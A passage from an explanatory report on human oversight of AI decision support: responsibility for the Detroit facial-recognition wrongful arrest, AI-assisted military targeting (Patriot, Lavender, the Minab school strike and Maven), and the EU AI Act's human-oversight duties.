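These cases show that a warning is not enough to prevent wrongful arrests, but we can't tell from them how often warnings fail, because cases where a detective heeds the warning and drops a bad lead go unreported. The settlement could help fill that gap, since it requires Detroit to audit every arrest and warrant that followed a match between February 2017 and August 2023, and to tell prosecutors about those that lacked independent evidence.

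A detective can also misunderstand what a label means by further investigation. Bussa could have believed he was following the instruction when he arranged the line-up. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, says in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that police had treated matches as a magic bullet instead of a lead to corroborate. The new rules are more likely to work because they specify what a detective must have before taking the next step. They resemble the EU's rule that two people must separately verify certain biometric identifications, but they require separate evidence as well as separate people.

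### Was the detective a moral crumple zone?

Elish took the term "moral crumple zone" from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that blaming the operator similarly protects the technology and the company behind it.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable case. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but spent the next four seconds misclassifying her, because Uber had not programmed it to recognise people crossing the road outside a crossing. It warned the human operator 0.2 seconds before impact, about the time a person needs to react. The operator had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, and she bore all the criminal liability. She was at fault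 for not watching the road, but Uber had built a system that depended on her constant attention even after 19 minutes with nothing to do.

Bussa resembles her in some ways, because he had no influence on the choice of software and the report he received did not show how confident the software was. But he had eleven weeks between taking over the case and holding the line-up, and he chose the witness and wrote the warrant request. If the complaint is accurate, he had far too much control over the investigation to count as a bystander who took the blame for a machine.

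Elish's idea still explains part of the case, because people who deserve blame can also shield others who deserve it. When Craig blamed sloppy detectives, he drew attention away from the department's lack of rules and training. The settlement carries some of the same risk, since it makes any violation of the facial recognition policy major misconduct punishable by dismissal. Commanders who sign off on a bad arrest could also be dismissed, but the officials who set the training budget probably will not be.

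### Was there a responsibility gap?

Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, argued that such gaps can arise because the makers and users of a machine that learns may be unable to predict or control what it does.

Everyone involved in Detroit could have known that the software would sometimes pick an innocent person, because the report said that a match was not an identification. That knowledge is enough to make them responsible for acting on a match without checking it, even though nobody could have predicted that the software would pick Williams. Similarly, a restaurant that serves chicken it knows may be bad is responsible if a customer falls ill, even if it did not know which customer that would be.

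A gap in responsibility is easier to imagine if the police do everything right. Suppose the software picks a man who closely resembles the thief, his phone was near the shop, he has no alibi, and an honest eyewitness mistakenly identifies him. The police might then arrest an innocent man on good evidence. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame, but this can also happen without software, and the city could still owe him compensation and an explanation.

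Some people reply to Matthias that there is never a gap, because the people who built, bought and authorised a system are responsible for what follows. This reply is convincing when applied to the police department, which used a tool it knew was fallible before it had any rules for using it. It is less convincing if it means that responsibility always lies with those at the top. DataWorks did not choose the still or write the warrant request, and Craig did not know about the case at every stage. Holding them responsible requires identifying something they should have done differently, such as blocking searches with unusable images or training detectives before giving them matches.

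### Was the detective at fault because he could have checked?

The opposite view is that the software makes little difference to Detective Bussa's responsibility. He had to establish probable cause, and the report included an instruction to investigate further, which he could have done. According to the complaint, Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, and a basic inquiry into his whereabouts would have cleared him. It might not have, since the evidence was seven months old, but Bussa apparently never checked.

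This view is correct about the warrant request. Automation bias might explain why a detective believes a match, but not why he would leave out that his witness had not seen the crime. The magistrate needed to know that whether the lead came from software or an anonymous phone call.

But that view explains only part of what happened. If a department gives hundreds of detectives a persuasive tool without training, it should expect some of them to misuse it. Disciplining each one afterwards would not prevent the next wrongful arrest. Detectives have a duty to check the match, but the department is also responsible for making it likely that they do.

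### Shared responsibility

These accounts need not compete, because the department can be more responsible without the detective being less so. If either the detective or the prosecutor had asked for independent evidence, Williams probably would not have been arrested. Each could have prevented the whole arrest, so neither can claim to be responsible for only half of it. The detective would be no less blameworthy if a third careless person had also signed the request.

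People can still be responsible to different degrees. The sergeant from timekeeping signed something he was not qualified to judge, which is less serious than writing a misleading request, but his fault doesn't reduce the detective's. Someone else's conduct reduces a person's responsibility only if it limited what that person could know or do, as the lack of training may have done for Bussa.

Compensation is different, because a court may need to divide a sum such as Williams's $300,000. Chiodo and colleagues suggest a model from British asbestos cases. Workers had inhaled fibres at several employers, and nobody could tell which employer's fibres had caused their mesothelioma, a type of cancer. In 2006 the House of Lords held each employer liable in proportion to the worker's exposure there, so an employer that accounted for 30% of the exposure paid 30% of the damages. Within months, Parliament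 passed the Compensation Act 2006, which lets a mesothelioma victim claim the full amount from any of the responsible employers. The employers then divide the cost among themselves. A similar rule for AI systems would spare an injured person from proving how much the software contributed.

### How having a choice affects people's sense of responsibility

People's sense of responsibility may not match their control. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this with 274 people who watched videos from a delivery drone that got into trouble ten times. Each time, they saw six actions and had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI either left all six available or greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

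In the last round, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt for it. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. Participants with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly from each other.

Having only one available action also improved decisions in the first nine rounds, but reducing the choice from six actions to two did not. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off between safety and the overseer's responsibility. In this experiment, the support helped only when it left the person no choice, so it is hard to see what the person contributed.

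In the last round, none of the participants could have prevented the crash, but those with a choice of actions felt more responsible for it. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering pseudo-choices, which are apparent options that cannot change the outcome. An organisation could use them to lead operators to blame themselves for its failures.

The participants were online workers with little at stake and no expertise, and an unavoidable crash is an unusual case. The results on how they judged the AI are also unclear. According to the summary, the AI's perceived responsibility did not change, but the detailed results show a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. Judgments of the developer did not differ.

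The Michigan State Police report gave Bussa one name and no alternatives, which may have had a similar effect to greying out the rest. But unlike someone with a single button, he could have asked for the other candidates or set the match aside and interviewed witnesses, though the report did little to encourage either.

### Arrangements that produce scapegoats

Chiodo and colleagues sort the failures of human-in-the-loop systems into five categories, which they apply to the Uber crash and the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris. At Notre-Dame, a new employee received an alarm that did not give the fire's location, and a guard searched the wrong building. The categories also fit the Williams case.

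| Category | What apparently went wrong in Detroit |
|---|---|
| The AI itself | It matched the thief to an innocent man's expired licence photo |
| Process and workflow | A sergeant without relevant experience approved the warrant request |
| Interface between person and machine | The report showed neither the confidence score nor other candidates |
| The human | The detective treated a lead as a "hit" |
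| Outside circumstances | The shop did not want to make its staff appear in court |

Only one row concerns the detective's judgment, although he could have made up for the failures in several others. An investigation that looked only at him would leave the failures in the other rows uncorrected. Chiodo and colleagues therefore want courts to be cautious about holding the human solely liable, except when that person was malicious or seriously negligent. Even then, they argue, the designers should have built in safeguards. If the allegations about the warrant request are true, Bussa might well fall under that exception.

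They also argue that the risk depends on how the person and the system work together, which they describe using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can query an outside source, in this case a person. In "trivial monitoring", the program needs no answer from the person, who can only let it continue or stop it, like the operator in the Uber car. In "endpoint action", the program does its work and the person provides one answer at the end. In "involved interaction", the program can query the person repeatedly, and each answer changes what it does next. For example, a credit system might prompt a loan officer to choose a substitute for an applicant's missing credit history.

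Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction where the stakes are high, because the person can correct the system before it reaches a conclusion. However, they see an unavoidable trade-off between giving people more influence and being able to hold them responsible, because after many exchanges nobody may be able to tell whether the person or the AI caused a mistake.

This problem is real if assigning responsibility requires working out how much the person and the software each contributed. It is smaller if responsibility can be shared, because one can still ask what the person knew, what she could have changed and whether she took reasonable care. In Detroit, the dates, photos and signatures were enough to answer most of those questions without an explanation of how the software had matched Williams's face.

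## Military targeting with AI recommendations

Soldiers who act on a computer's advice may have a minute or less to check it, while Detective Bussa had eleven weeks to find out whether the software had picked the right man. Soldiers' mistakes can also kill people. Armed forces nevertheless describe the arrangement much as banks and insurers do, saying that the system recommends and an officer decides. The problem predates today's AI, and official inquiries examined it closely after two shootings in the 2003 Iraq war.

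### The Patriot shootings

On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them by how they fly. Its computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their screen showed such a missile coming straight at them, and they fired.

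Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered such missiles from around the world, and the board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The crew had sent an electronic signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic.

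The board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but the training focused on generic threats and did not teach them to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. A 2005 report on Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described the system's operation as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That may be the right approach during a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

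With so many friendly aircraft flying, it is dangerous to trust even very accurate software. If every flight passed within range of a battery and the software misclassified only one in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. A crew that fired at every alarm would be firing at its own side almost a third of the time.

The crew that shot down the Tornado was in the loop, but their screen showed it as a missile, and the aircraft's silence seemed to confirm this. They had no independent information that would have let them correct the computer.

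### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and controls that trained operators can readily understand.

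An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks by missiles or other objects. Patriot seems to be one of these.

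A semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank them, but it attacks only targets that the operator has selected. The directive does not require senior review for such weapons. It also excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", whether or not they are autonomous.

| Arrangement | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| A drone finds a target and attacks it without asking anyone | Autonomous weapon, usually with senior review |
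| A missile homes in on a target that an officer selected | Semi-autonomous weapon, no senior review |
| Planning software recommends a building and an officer approves the strike | Probably outside the directive; semi-autonomous at most |

Software that recommends targets usually falls outside the strictest rules on autonomous weapons, because a person selects the targets and the software does not fire. The definitions of such weapons do not depend on how long an officer has to decide or how often she disagrees with the software. Even if she approves every recommendation within seconds, the software does not count as an autonomous weapon, although it may have determined nearly every target.

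European companies relied on similar reasoning about credit scores until the SCHUFA ruling, in which the Court of Justice treated a score as a decision because banks nearly always followed it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a comparable change for weapons, in which the Pentagon would treat the whole "kill chain", including software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as a weapon system. Such a rule is hard to limit, since a database of satellite photographs also contributes to strikes. It could apply only to software that proposes or ranks specific targets, which would cover the systems that most resemble a decision-maker and exclude the database. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would update the existing definitions but keep their basic structure.

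The requirement of "appropriate" human judgment is also vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase in the new version of its directive without clarifying it. The flexibility has a purpose, because a crew intercepting a missile can't deliberate for as long as staff planning an attack on a fixed building. But an officer given twenty seconds can't tell from the directive whether that is enough.

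This version may be replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried update could endanger American and allied troops if it shortened testing or left less room for human judgment.

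Policy may also be moving toward less direct human control. In April the Pentagon quietly revised its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that humans currently initiate actions, but the new text envisages systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". That would put the officer on the loop. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The reply and the report can both be true, because the passage on AI-initiated action is about the future.

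The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together its scattered drone programmes. It aims to have the command working at a basic level by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Lavender

The best-known account of officers approving targets within seconds comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said the army had used to mark suspected militants. The officers said they had taken part, but outsiders have not been able to check their account against the army's records.

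According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance data on Gaza's residents to rate how likely each person was to belong to an armed group. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The number depended on where staff set the rating threshold, so part of the decision about whom to target came before any officer saw a name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

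The officers also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. Its mistakes included police officers, relatives of militants and people who happened to share a militant's name. If the figures are right and apply to the whole list, they imply the following:

- Twenty seconds for each of 37,000 people comes to 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. One person could do it in just over five 40-hour weeks.
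- An error rate of 10% means that Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

The first figure is only a rough total, because one officer's habit may not have been typical. The second is not a death toll, because the report does not establish how many people on the list the army attacked or how many of those it had wrongly marked.

Spending more than twenty seconds on each target might not have helped if the officers still checked only whether the target was a man. They reasoned that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. A policeman whom Lavender had confused with a militant would pass this check because he was a man. If all 3,700 errors concerned men, the check would catch none of them.

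The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. The army's account differs from the officers' partly over labels, since such a database could also produce a rating. The substantive disagreement is over what the analysts did. The army described what its rules require, while the officers described a routine in which those rules had little effect. Records of how long each review took and how often analysts rejected a name could show which account is closer to the truth.

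### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg report that the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials involved in a Pentagon investigation. That investigation was still unpublished in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

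The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that it was separate from the base by 2017, and a year later it had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. One American analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

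That listing went into Maven, software made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff plan operations, from choosing targets to commanding the attack. The officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The government had ordered an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

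Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials considered this excessive reliance on AI. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Strong: analysts identified Tomahawk fragments and officials confirmed it anonymously, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility |
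| The target record was years out of date | Strong: satellite images support the officials' account |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Reported by unnamed officials; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| AI chose the school as a target | Not established |

The last row needs care because some coverage goes further than the evidence. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school. Bloomberg's text is less definite: staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it "emerged" as one of those recommended for the first day. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not show that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans keep the final say over what to attack and when.

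If the officials' account is right, this was an omission error like those in Skitka's flight simulator. Staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong, though the software's maker says the software was not meant to find such problems. The error was also harder for them to catch than it was for the Allegheny screeners, who could read the correct records when their tool displayed a wrong score. The targeting staff would have had to look beyond the main database, at the analyst's note or recent images of the site.

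An outdated record could also have misled people working without AI. The speed of preparation probably mattered because it left less time to check again. Hegseth had also cut most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, including Central Command's, which went from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site, and it is unclear from Bloomberg's report whether a review would have caught the mistake.

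In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another on the same day were war crimes. It concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council, which received the mission's report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights". The duty to verify a target applies however the attacker chose it, so using software that falls outside Directive 3000.09 gives a commander no legal defence.

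### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In the same month, the Pentagon was in a dispute with one of its AI suppliers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Anthropic refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use. When the talks failed in February 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk. An appeals court has since upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline on the page of C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

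Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon held that the law and its own policies already limit how it uses AI, and that a supplier should not add restrictions. The Pentagon's argument has some merit because elected governments, unlike companies, answer for military decisions. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies, and a contract is one of the few ways a developer can insist on a limit it considers necessary for safety. The June memorandum makes such contracts less likely. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to restrict government use of their products.

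The disputed limit would not have applied to most of the systems described here. Anthropic objected to weapons that select and engage targets with no person involved, which is close to the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. Software that proposes a list of targets for an officer to approve is compatible with that limit, even if the officer approves the list very quickly.

### Meaningful human control

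Campaigners have long wanted a standard that requires more than a person taking the last step. In 2013 the British group Article 36 popularised the term "meaningful human control", which means that a person must control a weapon well enough to answer for what it does. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers of technology, defined the idea more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), setting two conditions that apply to the people, machines and procedures as a whole.

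The tracking condition requires the arrangement to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. The presence of children is a strong reason not to bomb a building, so an arrangement that tracks this reason would not bomb it if children were there. One can test for tracking by asking whether the outcome would have changed if the relevant fact had been different.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The condition is not met if only an engineer knows the software's weaknesses and only an officer knows that she will take the blame.

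In Minab, the site changed from a military compound to a school but remained a target. The arrangement therefore failed to track the most important reason against the strike, regardless of whether the software, the database or the people were most at fault. It is harder to judge from outside whether the tracing condition was met. The staff who expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence did not understand what it did, but a commander or planner may have known that nobody was checking for it.

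Lavender, as the officers described it, also failed to track the relevant reasons, because the final check could not distinguish a militant from a policeman with a similar pattern of calls. But it may well have met the tracing condition. If commanders had seen the error rate and approved the system anyway, they understood roughly what it would do. There would then be no responsibility gap, because those commanders would be fully responsible for the army's poor control of the system.

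The Patriot crew acted on a false classification and had not learned to recognise one. The officials who set the broad criteria and wrote the training were better placed to foresee that a friendly aircraft could meet those criteria. The outcome can therefore be traced more readily to those officials than to the crew.

Neither condition sets a minimum time for review. A crew with one minute could have meaningful control if the designers had narrowed the criteria, the radio links worked and training covered false alarms. An officer with an hour might lack it if every document in front of her repeated the same outdated record. The ability to distinguish these cases is an advantage over a rule that only requires a human in the loop. But the conditions are hard to enforce, because people disagree about which reasons matter and how reliably a system must respond to them. Two commanders may differ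 over how many civilian deaths a military target can justify, and the conditions do not resolve that disagreement.

Armies could measure part of tracking by adding known schools and clinics to a practice list of recommended targets and counting how many the officers reject. Dratsch and colleagues ran a similar test with mammograms. The exercise would need the time limits and workload of a real operation, because officers who do well with ten targets in a quiet room may do badly with several hundred.

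### The case for recommendation systems

Supporters argue that AI can make attacks more precise. Software can compare more images and reports than any analyst has time to review, and it does not get tired. People also make mistakes in choosing targets. In August 2021, before Maven became central to American operations, the US military misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike.

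AI can also check targets that people have chosen. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that after the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence and looks for reasons to rule a target out. It has reportedly caught some anomalies. Such a function could have found the analyst's 2019 note with access to the system that held it. It would also make the staff's expectation more reasonable, though they would still need to know which problems it can miss.

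No army appears to have published a comparison of error rates with and without AI, so the claim that AI makes targeting more precise remains unproven. Even if it is true, the number of targets matters too. In a hypothetical example, a planning staff has 100 working hours, and each target takes 90 minutes to assemble by hand and 30 minutes to verify. If software removes nearly all the assembly work and verification still takes 30 minutes, the staff can process nearly 200 targets instead of 50.

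| | Targets | Time to verify each | Share wrong | Wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 50 | 30 minutes | 6% | 3 |
| With software, same number of targets | 50 | 2 hours | 2% | 1 |
| With software, many more targets | 1,000 | 6 minutes | 4% | 40 |

In both cases the software makes each target more likely to be right, but in the last row the staff approve 40 wrong targets instead of three. A commander might reply that hitting 1,000 targets at once ends a war sooner and saves lives. This is possible but hard to show. The benefit to civilians depends on whether commanders use the time they save to verify targets or to attack more of them.

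Better records are a more modest advantage. Software can log which sources supported a target, who approved it and how long they looked. Investigators could use the log to find out whether an officer had any real chance to notice a mistake, which would make it harder to blame the last person in the chain by default. But records help only if someone outside that chain can see them, and the investigation into the Minab strike remained secret months after it was nearly complete.

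Supervision inside the Pentagon also looks limited. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials who were each building a military AI project, including some projects for identifying targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so this may improve. The division that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

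### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts has been drafting possible elements of an agreement, and was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a result. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that added consultations in New York. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force.

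The experts' draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. An agreement based on that description would probably exclude both Lavender and Maven, because an officer approves the targets. The draft calls for human judgment and control suited to the context, but only for autonomous weapons. Since 2024 the General Assembly has discussed military AI more broadly, which could include recommendation systems. Those discussions are at an earlier stage, and countries that resist limits on autonomous weapons have little reason to accept stricter ones on software they describe as an aid to their officers.

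## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act exempts civilian software from its strictest rules if the software has little influence on decisions. The Act does not cover military systems, but software that recommends military targets usually avoids the strictest rules on autonomous weapons for a similar reason, because an officer approves each target. The AI Act also requires human oversight of the systems it regulates most strictly, partly because people may rely too much on a system that only gives advice. A company can therefore seek an exemption on the grounds that its system only assists a person, even though the Act treats that role as a reason for caution.

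The Act entered into force in August 2024. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of certain products, such as medical devices, or if its use is listed in Annex III. The list includes recruitment, credit assessment, the administration of justice, and public authorities' decisions to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

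A hypothetical benefits agency buys software that gives every claimant a fraud score from 0 to 100, based on their income, past addresses and earlier claims. A caseworker opens the file of anyone who scores above 80 and decides whether to suspend their payments.

### The exemption for systems that only assist

Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the provision, gives four conditions, and a system needs to meet only one of them:

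- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting scanned documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a caseworker's letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A tool that tells managers when one office suspends far more payments than usual might qualify.
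- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating a claimant's documents.

The fraud score is high-risk however carefully the caseworker reads the file. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and using personal data to estimate whether someone is cheating is profiling. The provider might claim that its software is only preparatory because the assessment begins when the caseworker opens the file, but that would not change the classification. The claim is also weak in itself, since the score determines whose files she opens.

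The exemption doesn't cover profiling, so it rarely applies to scores about individuals. COMPAS, SCHUFA's credit scores and the ratings that recruiters see all use personal data to evaluate people. The exemption is more useful to companies whose software handles documents or checks finished work.

The provider decides whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasons before selling the system, register the system and show the reasons to the authorities on request. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would determine a system's purpose from everything the provider publishes about it, including advertising. A company that promotes its software as a way to stop payments to fraudsters could not avoid the rules by excluding that use in its terms of service. It also could not avoid them by splitting the software into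 small parts and calling each one preparatory. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft would keep a component outside the high-risk category only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

The exemption depends mainly on what the provider intends, whereas the SCHUFA ruling depended on what banks did with the score. An agency that gives an exempt tool a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. It is less clear what happens if nobody changes the purpose but busy caseworkers gradually start to follow the tool's output.

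Some software falls outside the Act. According to the draft guidelines, not every automated decision-making system is an AI system, because the legal definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. Cigna's PxDx, which compares codes with a list, might not meet this definition. A benefits agency that suspends payments by a fixed rule could do as much harm as one that uses AI, without having to comply with the Act.

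### What the overseer must be able to do

Because the fraud score is high-risk, its provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things the system must enable the overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| The overseer must be able to | Example for the fraud score |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems | The caseworker knows that the score is unreliable for seasonal workers, and notices when the number of flags doubles after an update |
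| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that a high score may make innocent facts look suspicious |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 85 does not mean an 85% chance of fraud |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can close a flagged case and leave the payments alone |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | She can halt the flags without halting everyone's benefits |

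Article 14 names automation bias and specifically mentions systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. Lawmakers therefore recognised that a person can make the final decision and still defer too much to the system. But awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since training on it reduced only one of the two kinds of error among the students in Skitka's study.

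The list also leaves out independent information, such as the caller's account that helped the screeners in Allegheny County. A caseworker could have all five abilities and still see only the score and the data behind it. If the data wrongly show that a claimant has a second job, understanding the software will not help her discover that the job belongs to someone else with the same name.

Baum and Laux place the overseer that Article 14 requires on the loop, whereas a caseworker who must approve each suspension is in the loop. The same person may do both jobs, which they consider a problem that the system's design has to address. The caseworker sees one flagged file at a time, so she may never notice that the score flags far too many recent immigrants. A separate team that examines a sample every month could notice the pattern, but too late for the people whose payments had already stopped,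 so the agency needs both kinds of review.

Article 14 has an extra rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The exception covers authorities that can jail people by mistake, as happened to Robert Williams in Detroit.

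Even where the rule applies, its value depends on how independent the two people's judgments are. If each of them misses 40% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 16%. If the second person always agrees with the first, both will still miss 40%. Two people who compare the same blurred photo will probably make many of the same mistakes.

### What the agency must do

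The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the benefits agency itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The article sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case and leaves the agency free to organise its own resources. A regulator could argue that a caseworker with 300 flagged files a day lacks the "necessary support", but the agency could reply that it gave her a manual and a helpline. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains how to comply with the duty or how to enforce it. She also argues that the person meant to override the system is the one penalised. The alleged 1% target at naviHealth shows how that could happen.

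Other duties in Article 26 may help claimants more directly. The agency must tell people that it uses a high-risk system even if the system only assists with the decision, so it cannot avoid this duty by adding a caseworker. It must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk. When police search recorded images for a face, they may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output" of the search. The line-up in the Williams case might have satisfied that wording, although it added almost no evidence.

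### Later dates and unfinished guidance

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in the Digital Omnibus package, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers acted because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up enforcement authorities. They chose fixed dates, so the rules will apply even if the standards are still missing.

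The standards matter because "effectively overseen" is a vague requirement for an engineer. A harmonised standard turns such a requirement into specifications, and a company that follows them can presume it complies with the law. Without one, the fraud score's provider has to work out for itself what screen, warning or stop button would be suitable.

An agency that already uses such a score may have longer to comply. The Act covers systems introduced before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the draft guidelines, systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private lender's old scoring system has no such deadline, so it could stay outside the rules until the lender significantly changes its design.

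The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. They are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans further guidelines on how to meet the requirements. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, already has a guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

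### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's research service, ran an online experiment with human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

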